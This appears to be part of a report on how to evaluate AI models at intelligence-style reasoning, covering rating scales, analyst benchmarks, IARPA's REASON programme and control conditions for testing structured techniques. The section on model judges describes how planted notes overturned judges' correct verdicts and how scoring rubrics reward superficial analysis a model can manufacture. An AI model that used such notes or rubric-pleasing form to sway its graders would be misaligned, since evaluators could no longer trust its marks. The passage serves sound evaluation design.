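Agreement does not show that the marks measure good reasoning either, since fifteen people could all be impressed by the same confident prose. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, an online appeal from researchers working on the problem, points out that nobody knows whether the rating scale measures what it is meant to. The researchers were developing an alternative that checks for particular flaws in reasoning. This would suit a test of models, since an examiner can plant a flaw, such as a source counted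 twice, and see whether the marker finds it. Researchers outside government have a more basic difficulty, because the document describing the scale did not appear to be publicly available when van Gelder (2019) reviewed the scale in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*.

Some of the standards are easier to mark when the examiner breaks them into smaller requirements. Gerald McMahon, an intelligence analyst in the US government, did this for two of them in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). He imagines an AI tool that summarises the surveillance of a suspected spy. The tool should report that the driver went through red lights and the wrong way down a street before it calls the driving "evasive", and it should cite a source for that interpretation. If a new report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its findings. An examiner could add that report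 to the file and see whether the interpretation changes.

A program can do part of the scoring, such as checking for citations and approved probability terms. *LLM-rubric scoring of analytic standards (ICD-203)*, the design note for a small open-source project, takes this approach and uses a language model to judge the rest. The project has not yet checked the model's scores against human ones, and the note recommends using the model's scores only to track changes over time.

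### Tests based on analysts' work

The most realistic benchmark of analysts' work comes from cybersecurity. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses material from the daily work of a large technology company. The model first decides which of 488 articles deserve attention and how urgent they are, then searches the web for more about 55 incidents. Finally, it extracts technical traces of attacks, identifies the attackers' techniques, and writes about who was responsible and what went wrong. The written part uses 412 articles.

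The four systems tested, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training in the field, are now old. They found most of the relevant articles but also selected too many irrelevant ones. They explained the causes of incidents coherently but were poor at matching attackers' behaviour to a standard list of techniques.

The benchmark's scoring is as useful as its results. In a pilot, a sparse summary scored higher on a common measure of shared wording than a detailed one that analysts preferred. Chen and colleagues therefore marked the writing on qualities that experts care about, such as accuracy, completeness and sourcing, and also counted time and cost. However, the benchmark does not test ACH. It does not require a model to weigh rival explanations against each item of evidence, and it includes no altered files to show what the model's answer depends on.

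IARPA's REASON programme was designed instead to test whether AI can improve an analyst's own report. The software would comment on a draft's evidence and reasoning, much as a grammar checker comments on its grammar. It might find another report that contradicts the draft's main judgement, or point out a weak step in the argument. According to HSToday's summary of the call for proposals, the software might produce some comments by applying structured techniques automatically. IARPA's *REASON* page says that an independent team will test whether the systems help analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports.

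Proposals were due in May 2023, and DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* reports that the programme was planned in two phases of 24 and 18 months. No results from the independent tests appear to be public. They would be valuable because they could show whether comments from software improve analysts' judgements. The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, told DefenseScoop that the task is harder than checking grammar because no formal rules govern evidence and logic in real-life reasoning. The lack of formal rules also makes such comments hard to mark.

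### When the marker is a model

Having three trained people score each report is expensive, so most large tests use a model judge. The judge in HypoArena ranked models much as experts did, but a model judge can still misjudge individual answers.

The false notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts. The researchers tested four judges on five sets of tasks. They had each judge mark the work three times without a note and took the majority verdict, then repeated this with a note favouring the opposite verdict. The notes had more effect when they sounded certain and came from an expert, and the least effect when they came from another model. A note that named a source without giving an opinion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length, so the effect came from the opinion.

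More investigation did not reliably help. When they investigated longer, the two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often, while the two open-weight judges changed them less often. Instructions meant to counter the effect reduced the harmful changes but also led judges to ignore correct notes. Notes that falsely reported failure usually did more damage than notes that falsely reported success.

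These judges were marking software tasks, where they could often run a test to see whether the work was correct. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are harder to sway when work is easier to verify, although they did not measure this. If they are right, a judge marking a report on a foreign army's intentions may be even easier to sway. The judge should not see earlier marks, the name of the model that wrote the report, or a reviewer's opinion. In some tests the judge needs an answer key, and the examiner should occasionally supply a wrong one to measure how often the judge follows it.

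Disagreement between model judges can show where people are needed. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three financial analysts marked 4,052 items from reports on finance. The models disagreed on 616 items, and the analysts also disagreed on 60 per cent of those. An examiner could have people mark the disputed items and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because three models can agree and all be wrong.

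A judge scoring reports against a list of good qualities may also reward the appearance of analysis. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) tested a scoring guide for reviews of scientific papers and found that it rewarded qualities a well-prompted model can manufacture. A report on the border case might have sections on alternatives, assumptions and signs to watch for, and still count the informant twice. As a check, the judge should score some well-written reports that contain a planted error and some plain reports that are correct.

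### Comparing the technique with something

A good score on ACH means little without knowing how the model would have done otherwise. The same case files should go to four groups:

| Condition | What it receives | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The file and the question | Shows what the model does unaided |
| Unstructured reasoning of equal length | The same, with as much room to reason as the technique uses | Shows the effect of more thinking |
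| The technique | The same, with the steps of ACH or another technique | Shows any further effect of the steps |
| Human analysts | The same file, with half of them using the technique | Shows how people do on the same cases |

A model with a large allowance may stop early, so to match length, the examiner should run the technique first, record how much the model wrote on each case, and aim for the same amount in the unstructured condition. Any request to continue should be neutral, because pushing a model towards a different answer can make it abandon a correct one. All the model conditions should use the same answer format, because in the experiment on Chinese medicine, the format alone raised one model's score and lowered another's.

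Another condition would have the model answer directly several times, using the same amount of computation as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and average the probabilities. In that experiment, a majority vote over three direct answers beat the full structured method for one model. If averaging does as well as ACH on new cases, a user who wants only accuracy has little reason to prefer ACH.

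The human comparison needs random assignment, so that the more careful analysts do not all end up using the technique. Everyone should get the same file and the same training in what the probability words mean. Some of the analysts should have a spreadsheet, because a model can do long calculations in seconds and the test may otherwise mostly compare arithmetic. The British tribe problem would be a good starting point, because it has a calculated answer and results from fifty trainees. Its names and numbers would have to change, since the original is published.

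The technique condition provides marks for each step, and the best way to check whether those marks predict performance on real cases is to use events that have not happened yet. After marking the models' likelihood ratios on the synthetic files, the examiner would have the same models forecast political events over the following months and score the forecasts. A correlation between the step marks and the forecast scores would not be enough, because newer models tend to be better at both tasks. The step marks would have to predict forecast accuracy better than the models' scores with a plain prompt do.
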